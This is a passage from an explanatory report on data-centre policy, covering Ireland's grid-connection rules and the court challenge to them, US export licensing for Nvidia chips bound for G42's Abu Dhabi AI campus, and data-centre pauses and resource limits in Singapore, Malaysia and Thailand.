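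Delay is the more serious problem. The matching plant needs its own planning permission, equipment and grid connection, so a data centre now depends on two projects finishing instead of one. The industry still complained about waiting after the new policy came in. *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (The Irish Times, October 2026) reported an argument that connection delays deter developers from investing in Ireland, and quoted a lobbyist who said the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems. An official decision could change how cautiously EirGrid judges an application, but it would not add capacity to the lines around Dublin.

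### Gas and the court case

Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth say the policy will tie Ireland to fossil gas for decades. They took the CRU to the High Court, which in April 2026 gave them permission to proceed. In ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026), the groups argue that the policy breaches Ireland's climate act and EU rules on energy efficiency and environmental assessment. They add that the 80% target leaves out backup generation, which often burns gas.

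The six-year allowance starts separately for each site, so a data centre that first receives power in 2032 could run without any new renewables until 2038. The 80% requirement applies to the yearly total, so surplus wind power on a stormy night can offset gas burned on a calm evening. Gas plants supplying a 100 MW site at full load would emit about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

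But the policy does not require anyone to burn that gas. It requires data centres to have enough capacity, although the Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026) describes them as having to supply as much electricity as they take. A gas plant that sells into the wholesale market will often stand idle when wind power is plentiful, and a battery could also meet the requirement. The groups' argument is stronger as a prediction of what developers will choose, because de-rating makes batteries look expensive and a gas plant, once built, can operate for decades.

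The CRU's figures support that prediction. According to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026), the CRU found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes, more homes than Ireland has. The regulator warned that it would be hard to find enough gas in extreme cold. A rule meant to protect the electricity supply could therefore move part of the shortage to the gas network.

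One possible remedy was to offer data centres cheaper gas if they accepted interruptions. Three weeks after that report, the CRU told a parliamentary committee that it had ruled out reduced gas prices (Ní Aodha, 2026, *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator*). Under such an arrangement, a gas plant with no other fuel in store would also have lost its supply in cold weather, when the electricity grid is most likely to need the plant.

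The High Court began hearing the case in November 2026. The CRU's lawyers denied any breach of climate law and argued that the regulator's main role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026)). Irish law requires public bodies to act consistently with the national climate plan as far as practicable, so the ruling depends heavily on how much further the judge thinks a grid regulator could have gone. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons (2026) expects the challenge to affect data-centre development by increasing regulatory uncertainty. If the groups win, the CRU may have to rewrite the policy, and new data centres in Dublin could have no usable way to connect to the grid in the meantime. Friends of the Earth would probably accept that delay, since it asked parliament in September for a freeze on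 new data centres.

### Projects in 2026

A market survey by the electricity and gas network companies suggested that data centres could want another 5.8 GW in the medium term, more than six times their average load in 2025. As the British queue showed, such figures can include many projects that nobody will build. This one also does not count applications under the new policy.

The best-known projects of 2026 met their main obstacles in the planning system:

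| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ennis, County Clare: six data halls, €1.6 billion | Planning approval in 2024; the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2026 |
| County Mayo: an American company's data centre | Lost its planning permission on climate grounds in September 2026 |
| County Westmeath: campus with a solar farm, €1 billion | Stalled in July 2026 by up to ten planning appeals |

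The Mayo project is the clearest case of the Dublin stop pushing a data centre elsewhere. The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026) reports that the developer chose the west coast because of electricity constraints around the capital. The project still faced objections to data centres themselves. Rooney, a novelist from Mayo, argued that much of what they do is "pointless" advertising.

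The courts no longer prevent Art Data Centres from building in Ennis, but the new policy isn't the reason. The developer got planning approval more than a year before the CRU's decision and has spent the time since that approval defending it in court. The Irish Times' *High Court green light for €1.6bn Ennis data centre* (2026) reports that the judge who refused an earlier appeal in June thought the appeal rested on a "tendentious mischaracterisation" of the original judgment.

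## The UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi: a host that agrees and an exporter that must

Ireland hosts data centres but limits how many it will power. The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, wanted Abu Dhabi to have the largest AI campus outside the United States. It could direct its own utilities to supply the campus, and it chose a company controlled by its national security adviser to build it. But the campus needs Nvidia chips, which Nvidia could not export there without the US government's permission.

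American officials gave that permission in stages. In autumn 2025 they approved chips for American companies working in the UAE, and in November they approved a limited number for G42, the Emirati developer. In July 2026 they let G42 import AI chips without a licence, but only until April 2027. By December 2026 G42 had finished the buildings for the first 200 MW of a planned 5 GW.

### The agreement of May 2025

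Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, and Donald Trump unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would cover ten square miles and use nuclear, solar and gas power. Its planned capacity of 5 GW is nearly as much as Barakah, the country's only nuclear power station, can produce. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies.

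The first part is a 1 GW group of data centres called Stargate UAE. OpenAI is an anchor customer, and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost at $30 billion. Stargate UAE would have room for about 500,000 Blackwell GPUs, 16 times as many as the larger version of Stargate UK.

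The Commerce Department said the campus would let American cloud companies serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 2,000 miles of the UAE. It reserved the computing capacity for those companies and for other cloud providers that get approval, so the UAE would host far more compute than it controlled.

The two governments did not publish the number of chips. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At one point before Trump's visit, the plan had been for about 100,000 a year in total. In return the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received.

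The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than two and a half times its annual economic output of about $540 billion. It has not divided the sum into projects, so outsiders cannot check its progress. The dollar-for-dollar promise is easier to enforce, because American officials can hold back the next licence until they see the investment.

### Which chips need a licence

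The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues American export licences. Its rules also cover chips made with American technology in Taiwan or elsewhere, including all of Nvidia's AI chips.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on its processing power. BIS measures this with a score called total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into the upper control category. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992 and the H100 about 15,800, so this category covers nearly every GPU a new AI data centre would use. A lower category covers some weaker chips.

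The controls also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the relevant ones here are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo, including China). The 2022 controls were aimed mainly at China, but in 2023 BIS extended them to D:1 and D:4 because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4, so exporting AI chips to them required a licence from then on.

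### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It required a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide but exempted favoured buyers. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee describes three tiers of countries: those that could receive unlimited chips, those subject to a cap, and those that could receive none. The UAE was in the capped tier.

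The standard cap for a country in that tier was about 50,000 H100s, or the same computing power in other chips, up to 2027. Companies could avoid the cap by accepting security obligations. An authorised American cloud company could build in capped countries but put no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one of them. The rule was meant to keep most of the world's AI compute in the United States and its closest allies while still letting American companies sell abroad.

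Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, two days before the unveiling in Abu Dhabi, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS never issued a replacement, and in July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

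The withdrawal removed the cap, and the Senate staff report quotes an estimate that the UAE could now receive three or four times as many chips. But the 2023 licence requirement remained. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that the chips "did not flow" after the May announcement, because every sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed approval and BIS was slow to give it.

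### Licences for American companies, then for G42

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported the first licences under the agreement, which covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle (Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025)). An American official said the approval followed concrete Emirati plans to invest the same amount in the United States. None of the chips were for G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes the company offering "gold-standard" measures against diversion while its own applications were still pending.

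Microsoft said in November that it had received its licences in September, so some approvals may have come before the ones Bloomberg described or been part of the same batch. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reports that the September licences covered more than 60,000 chips, on top of the more than 21,000 Microsoft already had in the country under Biden-era licences. Microsoft gave both totals in A100-equivalents in its announcement, so the number of new Blackwell chips was much smaller.

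Trump had said in a television interview broadcast the day before that the most advanced chips would go to nobody "other than the United States". But on 19 November his Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chip. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies and said it would monitor compliance (Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

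G42 had waited six months for approval. The delay frustrated Emirati officials but probably did not slow the campus, because G42 finished its first two buildings more than a year after the approval. The wait did help American officials bargain, since the UAE drew up its investment plans and G42 improved its security offer while they waited.

### How much of the campus 35,000 chips would fill

| | GB300s | Power at 2 kW each | Compared with the first 200 MW |
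|---|---|---|---|
| G42's November 2025 approval | 35,000 | 70 MW | 35% |
| G42's planned share for one year | 100,000 | 200 MW | 100% |
| Planned yearly total for the UAE | 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 500% |

The chips covered by G42's own approval would use about a third of the first 200 MW. If the 200 MW also has to power the cooling, their share rises to 40–44%. American companies would have to bring the chips for the rest, about 65,000 GB300s if all 200 MW goes to computing.

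The approval limited computing power rather than the number of chips, so G42 would reach the limit with fewer chips if it bought Nvidia's newer Rubin ones. The public statement also did not tie the chips to the campus, so G42 could have put some in its other Emirati data centres.

The planned 500,000 chips a year would be enough to fill all 5 GW in about five years. One year's supply would have far exceeded the diffusion rule's standard cap for a country. Even G42's 35,000 chips would have exceeded the cap if each GB300 counts as only two H100s, and by most measures it should count as more.

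### Licence-free until April 2027

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE out of the missile-technology group. That change alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS was by then enforcing it only for countries in the three D groups and for companies based in embargoed countries. The new rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), therefore kept a requirement specifically for the UAE and listed the recipients who would be exempt:

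- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company, but MGX still needs a licence.

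Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must answer within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally reviews export licences, has no stated role. This process makes approval quicker and gives fewer officials a chance to object.

For G42 and Core42, the exemption ends on 6 April 2027. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS says that the two must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could refer to ownership, headquarters or place of incorporation. The binding text is stricter: the exemption lapses on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 could still need BIS to act even if it sold itself to American owners.

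G42 is taking the condition seriously. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* relays a Bloomberg report from September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. After such a sale, the UAE would still have the campus on its territory but would no longer control the company behind its national AI programme. That would be an odd outcome for a government seeking sovereign compute, though G42 may find a form of American status that doesn't require selling a majority stake.

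BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). The UAE also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. The July rule removed the November limit of 35,000 chips for as long as the exemption lasts. The limit had never held back the campus, because G42's buildings were still unfinished.

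Humain received no such exemption. Saudi Arabia stayed in the missile group, so Humain still needs a licence to buy more than the amount BIS has approved. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the model if other Gulf states obtain similar treatment.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can use an American chip without possessing it, by renting computing time in a data centre abroad. For years BIS did not regard this as an export, a position it took in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

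In May 2025 BIS narrowed the gap slightly. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a company based in China would use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The requirement was hard to enforce, because a customer with such a purpose is unlikely to tell its supplier.

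A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country, whatever the compute is used for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked sites together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among them. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

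The new control also applies to the companies on the UAE list, because the July rule left BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users in force, and the control is one of them. G42 can import any number of chips without a licence until April, unless they are for a data centre that rents computing on this scale to a Chinese company.

The November rule also requires licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary judged the risk of diversion in these countries to be higher than normal.

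Most of the diffusion rule has now formally gone, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. This leaves a small legal question about whether unlisted Emirati buyers still need a licence for the most powerful chips, because the July rule based that requirement on the worldwide one in the diffusion rule. The November rule was meant to close loopholes, so BIS probably did not intend to release these buyers from the requirement.

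### What the UAE agreed to, and which terms are public

| Condition | Where it comes from | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reserved for American cloud companies and approved providers | May 2025 announcement | A general statement |
| About four-fifths of the chips for companies other than G42 | Officials speaking to Bloomberg | No official text |
| Security and reporting duties for G42 and Humain | November 2025 approval | That the duties exist, but not what they are |
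| Reduced AI ties with China | Reuters | No official text |
| Matching investment in the United States | July 2026 statement; the one-to-one ratio comes from officials speaking to Bloomberg | The promise, but not the amounts |
| G42 to become a US company or apply again | July 2026 rule | The date, but no definition |
| No large-scale computing for Chinese companies without a licence | November 2026 rule | The full text |

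The public texts are mostly general rules, and the unpublished ones mostly contain the terms specific to this deal. American law normally keeps individual export licences confidential. Some of that secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a site's security would help anyone trying to defeat it. But it also prevents anyone outside the two governments and the companies from judging whether the terms are strict. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supports the approvals, wants the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting requirements so that other companies know what to build.

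Some of G42's measures are known in outline. It operates what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a controlled part of its data centres for American chips. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on this environment and promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", a shared view of activity at the sites (Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The State Department had an interest in showing that the agreement was working, but it also had access to information that outside critics lacked.

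### The argument over the terms

The agreement divided Trump's officials. Some told Bloomberg that it lacked detailed security conditions for chips going to a region with close ties to Beijing. They also thought the United States had received too little in return, especially on China, for raising the planned number of chips from 100,000 to 500,000 a year.

G42's past gave reason for concern. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report on a 2022 American intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, G42 had given the Chinese company Huawei technology that was later used to improve two Chinese missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, but supported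 a partnership between G42 and Microsoft instead. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and G42 removed its Huawei equipment.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that refusing to export chips was the greater risk. He said Biden's limits had "forced these countries into China's arms", and the new policy would keep Chinese suppliers out of the Middle East. He also said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. The Middle East Institute adds that Gulf sites would increase the total compute available to American companies, which it sees as decisive in a long contest with China.

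The evidence from 2025 does not support the claim that the UAE could have turned to Huawei for a campus of this size. Huawei was offering potential customers a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, and remote access to better ones in China. A few thousand chips is less than 1% of the number the United States planned to approve each year, and Huawei had gained little business. Some American officials therefore concluded that Washington could have demanded more. Sacks's argument is more persuasive about the future, because Huawei may have more to sell later and a country that has already built its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software would find it expensive to switch.

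The critics were right about remote access in particular. Racks of GPUs would be difficult to steal from a guarded campus where American companies own most of the equipment and inspectors can count it, but counting would not reveal that a Chinese customer was renting them. The May 2025 announcement included a promise of stronger checks on customers, but BIS had no general rule against such rentals until November 2026. G42's undisclosed licence conditions may have covered them sooner.

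Enforcement is another weak point. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the agency's chief described its enforcement as understaffed in the month G42 received its exemption. The exemption reduces the number of applications staff must read, but it also removes a point at which they could ask who will use the chips.

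Some critics question the motives behind the deal as well as its terms. A July statement on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website calls the exemption part of a "corrupt deal". It alleges that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that Trump made $263 million from the transaction. Such a payment would be a serious conflict of interest, but it would not prove that it changed the decision. The administration had other reasons for a generous deal, including the investment and, by July, the UAE's help in the war.

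### War reaches the data centres

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a potential target, with a map that purportedly showed the site. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. The location might deter thieves and spies, but it also put the campus close to a wartime target.

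On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans. Four of the six people it spoke to said the 5 GW project would now probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. They were also considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east, so part of the project could be built outside the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

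G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This is consistent with the Reuters account. Two of the sources said the first phase, of 1 GW, would go ahead with some added protection, and the larger changes under consideration concerned the other 4 GW, which G42 had yet to build. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

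Spreading the computing across smaller sites would make it harder for one attack to disable everything, but the network would suit inference better than large training runs unless each site were still very large. Every site would need its own power connection and air defences. American officials would also have more buildings to inspect, which could make the security conditions harder to enforce just as G42 gained easier access to chips.

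Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. The UAE's fast permits and state-owned utilities still give it an advantage over Britain and Ireland, but companies must now weigh that advantage against the risk of attack.

### The first 200 MW

In December 2026 Khazna, the G42 company that builds and runs its data centres, announced that it had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems, and that preparations for the next phase were under way. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate (MEED's *Khazna completes works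 on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026)).

This is fast by international standards, even with a war. About nineteen months had passed since the ceremony in May 2025, compared with the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow in the UAE between project approval and the first running chips. But the schedule has little slack left. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* said in June that the first phase would be operating before the end of 2026, and in December the completed building was still being commissioned. The December announcement did not give the number of chips installed.

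G42 can be sure of importing chips without a licence for about four more months. That gives it a strong reason to order early, provided Nvidia can deliver and the buildings are ready. Under the July rule, OpenAI and Oracle can keep importing chips for Stargate UAE after April 2027, so chips could keep arriving at the campus even if G42, which built it, had to apply for a licence again.

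## Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand: pauses that move projects across a border

Singapore stopped approving most new data centres in 2019 because of the land, water and electricity they used. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021 and now has roughly as much capacity running as Singapore. Singapore's restrictions could explain around half of the capacity now running in Johor, but very little of the much larger amount that companies plan to build there. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than the one analysts often make, that a pause only moves data centres to the next country. Malaysian authorities have since tightened their own rules, and in September 2026 Thailand announced a pause covering 49 projects under construction.

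### Singapore's pause and the competitions that followed

Singapore's government told the industry about the pause in 2019. The Ministry of Trade and Industry gave parliament the terms in *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The state would release no more land for data centres, and nobody could develop new ones on state land already in use. Existing data centres could keep operating, but because the state owns most of the island's industrial land, the pause came close to stopping all new development.

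The ministry gave the speed of growth as its reason, and its figures support this. In the five years before the reply, the government approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, totalling 768 MW. In the previous five years, it approved 12, totalling 307 MW. The average capacity of a new data centre therefore rose from about 26 MW to 55 MW. W.Media's *Singapore to Lift Moratorium on Data Centres BUT with Prerequisites* reports that data centres used 7% of Singapore's electricity in 2020 and gives a forecast of 12% for 2030. Ireland's regulator did not act until the share there was about 14%.

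In January 2022 the government said that it had finished its review and would be "more selective" about new data centres. The ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) put the capacity then running at about 1,000 MW, in more than 70 data centres. Since then, companies have had to compete for a fixed amount of new capacity. Koh (2026), in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, describes both rounds:

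| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Awarded | 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity | 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and AirTrunk with ByteDance | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

The four winners of the second round were provisionally awarded 50 MW each and beat more than 16 other proposals. They must build on Jurong Island, an industrial area off the south-west coast, and take at least half of their power from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into the walls. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026) says only that officials will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months. Singapore is also writing efficiency standards into law and making operators' clean-energy pledges binding, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore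 sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*.

The shortage has continued since the pause ended in 2022. The two rounds released 280 MW, little more than a third of what the government had approved in the five years to early 2021. In May 2024 the government announced that it aimed to provide at least 300 MW more "in the near term", as the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025) confirms, but it took more than two years to award two-thirds of that. Projects can also take years to open after an award. Equinix expects to open the data centre from its 2023 award by the end of 2026.

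### Johor's growth

Property firms and analysts have counted Johor's data centre capacity at different times and in different ways. Some count only data centres that are running, while others also count those that companies are building or have announced.

| Date | Running in Johor | Running and planned in Johor | Running in Singapore | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW | – | about 1,000 MW | JLL; Singapore's government |
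| February 2024 | – | over 1,500 MW | – | DC Byte |
| January 2025 | nearly 400 MW | – | 1,072 MW | DC Byte |
| Mid-2025 | – | 5,800 MW | – | Knight Frank |
| May 2026 | 897 MW | – | – | Moody's |
| July 2026 | about 875 MW | 7,000 MW | – | JLL |
| 2026 | 1,110 MW | – | 1,118 MW | Knight Frank |

The starting figure comes from the property firm JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025). The market researcher DC Byte (2024) found that most of the 1,500 MW had appeared in the previous three years, and DC Byte (2025) supplied the next count. Knight Frank's figures come from The Star's *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles* (2025) and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*, and Moody's figure comes from Malay Mail's *Moody’s notes Johor integrates into Singapore strategies*. The counts for 2026 differ by more than 200 MW, so the table's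 figures don't form a single series. Even so, Johor's running capacity clearly grew much faster than Singapore's, increasing about a hundredfold in five years compared with about 12% for Singapore.

NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026) reports JLL's estimate that companies were building 1,500 MW in Johor. If that estimate is right, well over half of the planned 7,000 MW is neither running nor under construction.

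One campus in Johor makes up a large part of the capacity now running. It belongs to DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of China's GDS. According to Epoch AI, workers started clearing the land in June 2023. The site had about 50 MW running by the end of 2024 and 240 MW by January 2026, and has since reached 473 MW, with as much computing power as 584,000 H100s. DayOne's site in Singapore, which uses GDS's share of the capacity awarded in the first competition, is for 20 MW (NewsHub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*).

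### Water and power in Malaysia

Johor has vetted data centre applications more strictly since 2024. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that developers must now show where their electricity will come from, and that the state increasingly expects it to be renewable. In late 2025 the state also banned two categories of data centre that need up to 50 million litres of water a day. In February 2026, residents near the southern tip of Johor held Malaysia's first protests against a data centre.

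That ban excludes only extreme designs. In November 2026 a state official told Johor's assembly that the 19 data centres then operating had requested a combined 73 million litres of treated water a day, and that the state had approved 21 million, or 29% (EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output*). A single banned site could have taken more than twice as much as all 19. The limit on treated water probably affects ordinary projects more than the ban does, because it pushes them towards recycled water or closed cooling systems. The Chinese operator ZDATA says its Johor data centre runs entirely on treated wastewater.

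The water approved for data centres is 1.05% of Johor's treated water. Officials cited this figure to argue that drought and El Niño, not data centres, had lowered the reservoirs (Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026)). They are probably right about this year. But if companies built everything they have planned and used water at the same rate, the share would rise to about 8%, which would matter much more in a dry year.

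Electricity could become a bigger problem than water. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre uses as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. By that measure, 7,000 MW of data centres would use as much electricity as about three million households.

The federal government's own restrictions favour AI. In February 2026 it restricted data centres for other uses, citing energy concerns (pv magazine, *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns*, 2026). But the states control land and water. In October a federal minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, warned them against promising too much water, telling parliament that some projects had been approved without anyone considering the supply (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). Saidina (*Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air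 cukup*, 2026) reports a warning a month later that Malaysia would refuse a new data centre if the company could not secure enough water without harming household supplies.

Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, has not banned data centres outright. It checks projects against international efficiency standards and wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. A Selangor official told Reuters that data centres bring in a lot of capital but have done little for local businesses, which is a different complaint from Johor's.

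Even so, Malaysia's data-centre boom has continued. The country approved 33 data-centre and cloud projects worth about $8.5 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to TechRepublic. Malaysian officials are choosing between projects, as Singapore's do, but still accept far more of them.

### The permit for American chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry also began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment. The ministry relied on a clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on the official control list if the sender knows, or has reason to suspect, that they will be misused.

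The rule came as American concern about smuggling was growing. In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors had charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would end up using servers, some of which had gone on to Malaysia. The permit gave Malaysian officials a legal reason to question such a shipment. A re-export might still need an American licence as well.

The permit had very little effect on Malaysia's data-centre industry, because it applies only when chips leave the country. A company can import GPUs, install them in Johor and rent them to a Chinese customer without needing one. The American rules of November 2026 cover both such rentals and chip shipments to Malaysia, which suggests that the permit had not resolved the US government's doubts.

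Those rules could slow Johor more than any local restriction, because Tencent and Alibaba have both invested there.

### OpenAI and Firmus

In September 2026 OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian company that builds AI data centres, for dedicated capacity at two sites in Malaysia. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) describes OpenAI as an anchor customer. The agreement is a firmer commitment than OpenAI made for Stargate UK, where it promised only to "explore" taking capacity.

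The size of the Malaysian sites is less clear. Firmus said the agreement brought its contracted capacity to more than 900 MW, but that total covers all its customers and sites. ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), a Russian report, lists seven Firmus projects in Australia, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia. Five are unfinished, due within 24 months, and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Firmus had not previously disclosed plans for Malaysia, and neither company has said which state the sites are in.

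OpenAI said that the new capacity in Malaysia would serve growing demand in the region and around the world. Its plans for South Korea had stalled by the time of the deal, but that does not show that the deal replaced them, and there is no sign that Singapore had turned the company away. OpenAI needs a great deal of computing, and Malaysia may have been one of the places that could supply it soonest.

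The new American licensing rule came about ten weeks after the deal. If Firmus buys the chips, it may need a licence that OpenAI would not need, because OpenAI is American and Firmus is not.

### What Thailand paused

Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, chaired the first meeting of the country's new data centre policy board on 4 September 2026. The board ordered a temporary pause on 49 projects under construction and 117 awaiting permission, according to *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (The Nation Thailand, 2026). *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that construction on the 49 had stopped. CNA's *Thailand suspends construction of 49 data centres amid safety, environmental concerns* (Saiyasombut, 2026) also reports a suspension.

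But Danucha Pichayanan, who heads the state planning agency, told the news agency AFP that officials had asked the 49 developers to cooperate and that the government had no power to order a halt (EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects*). Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* also calls the pause a request.

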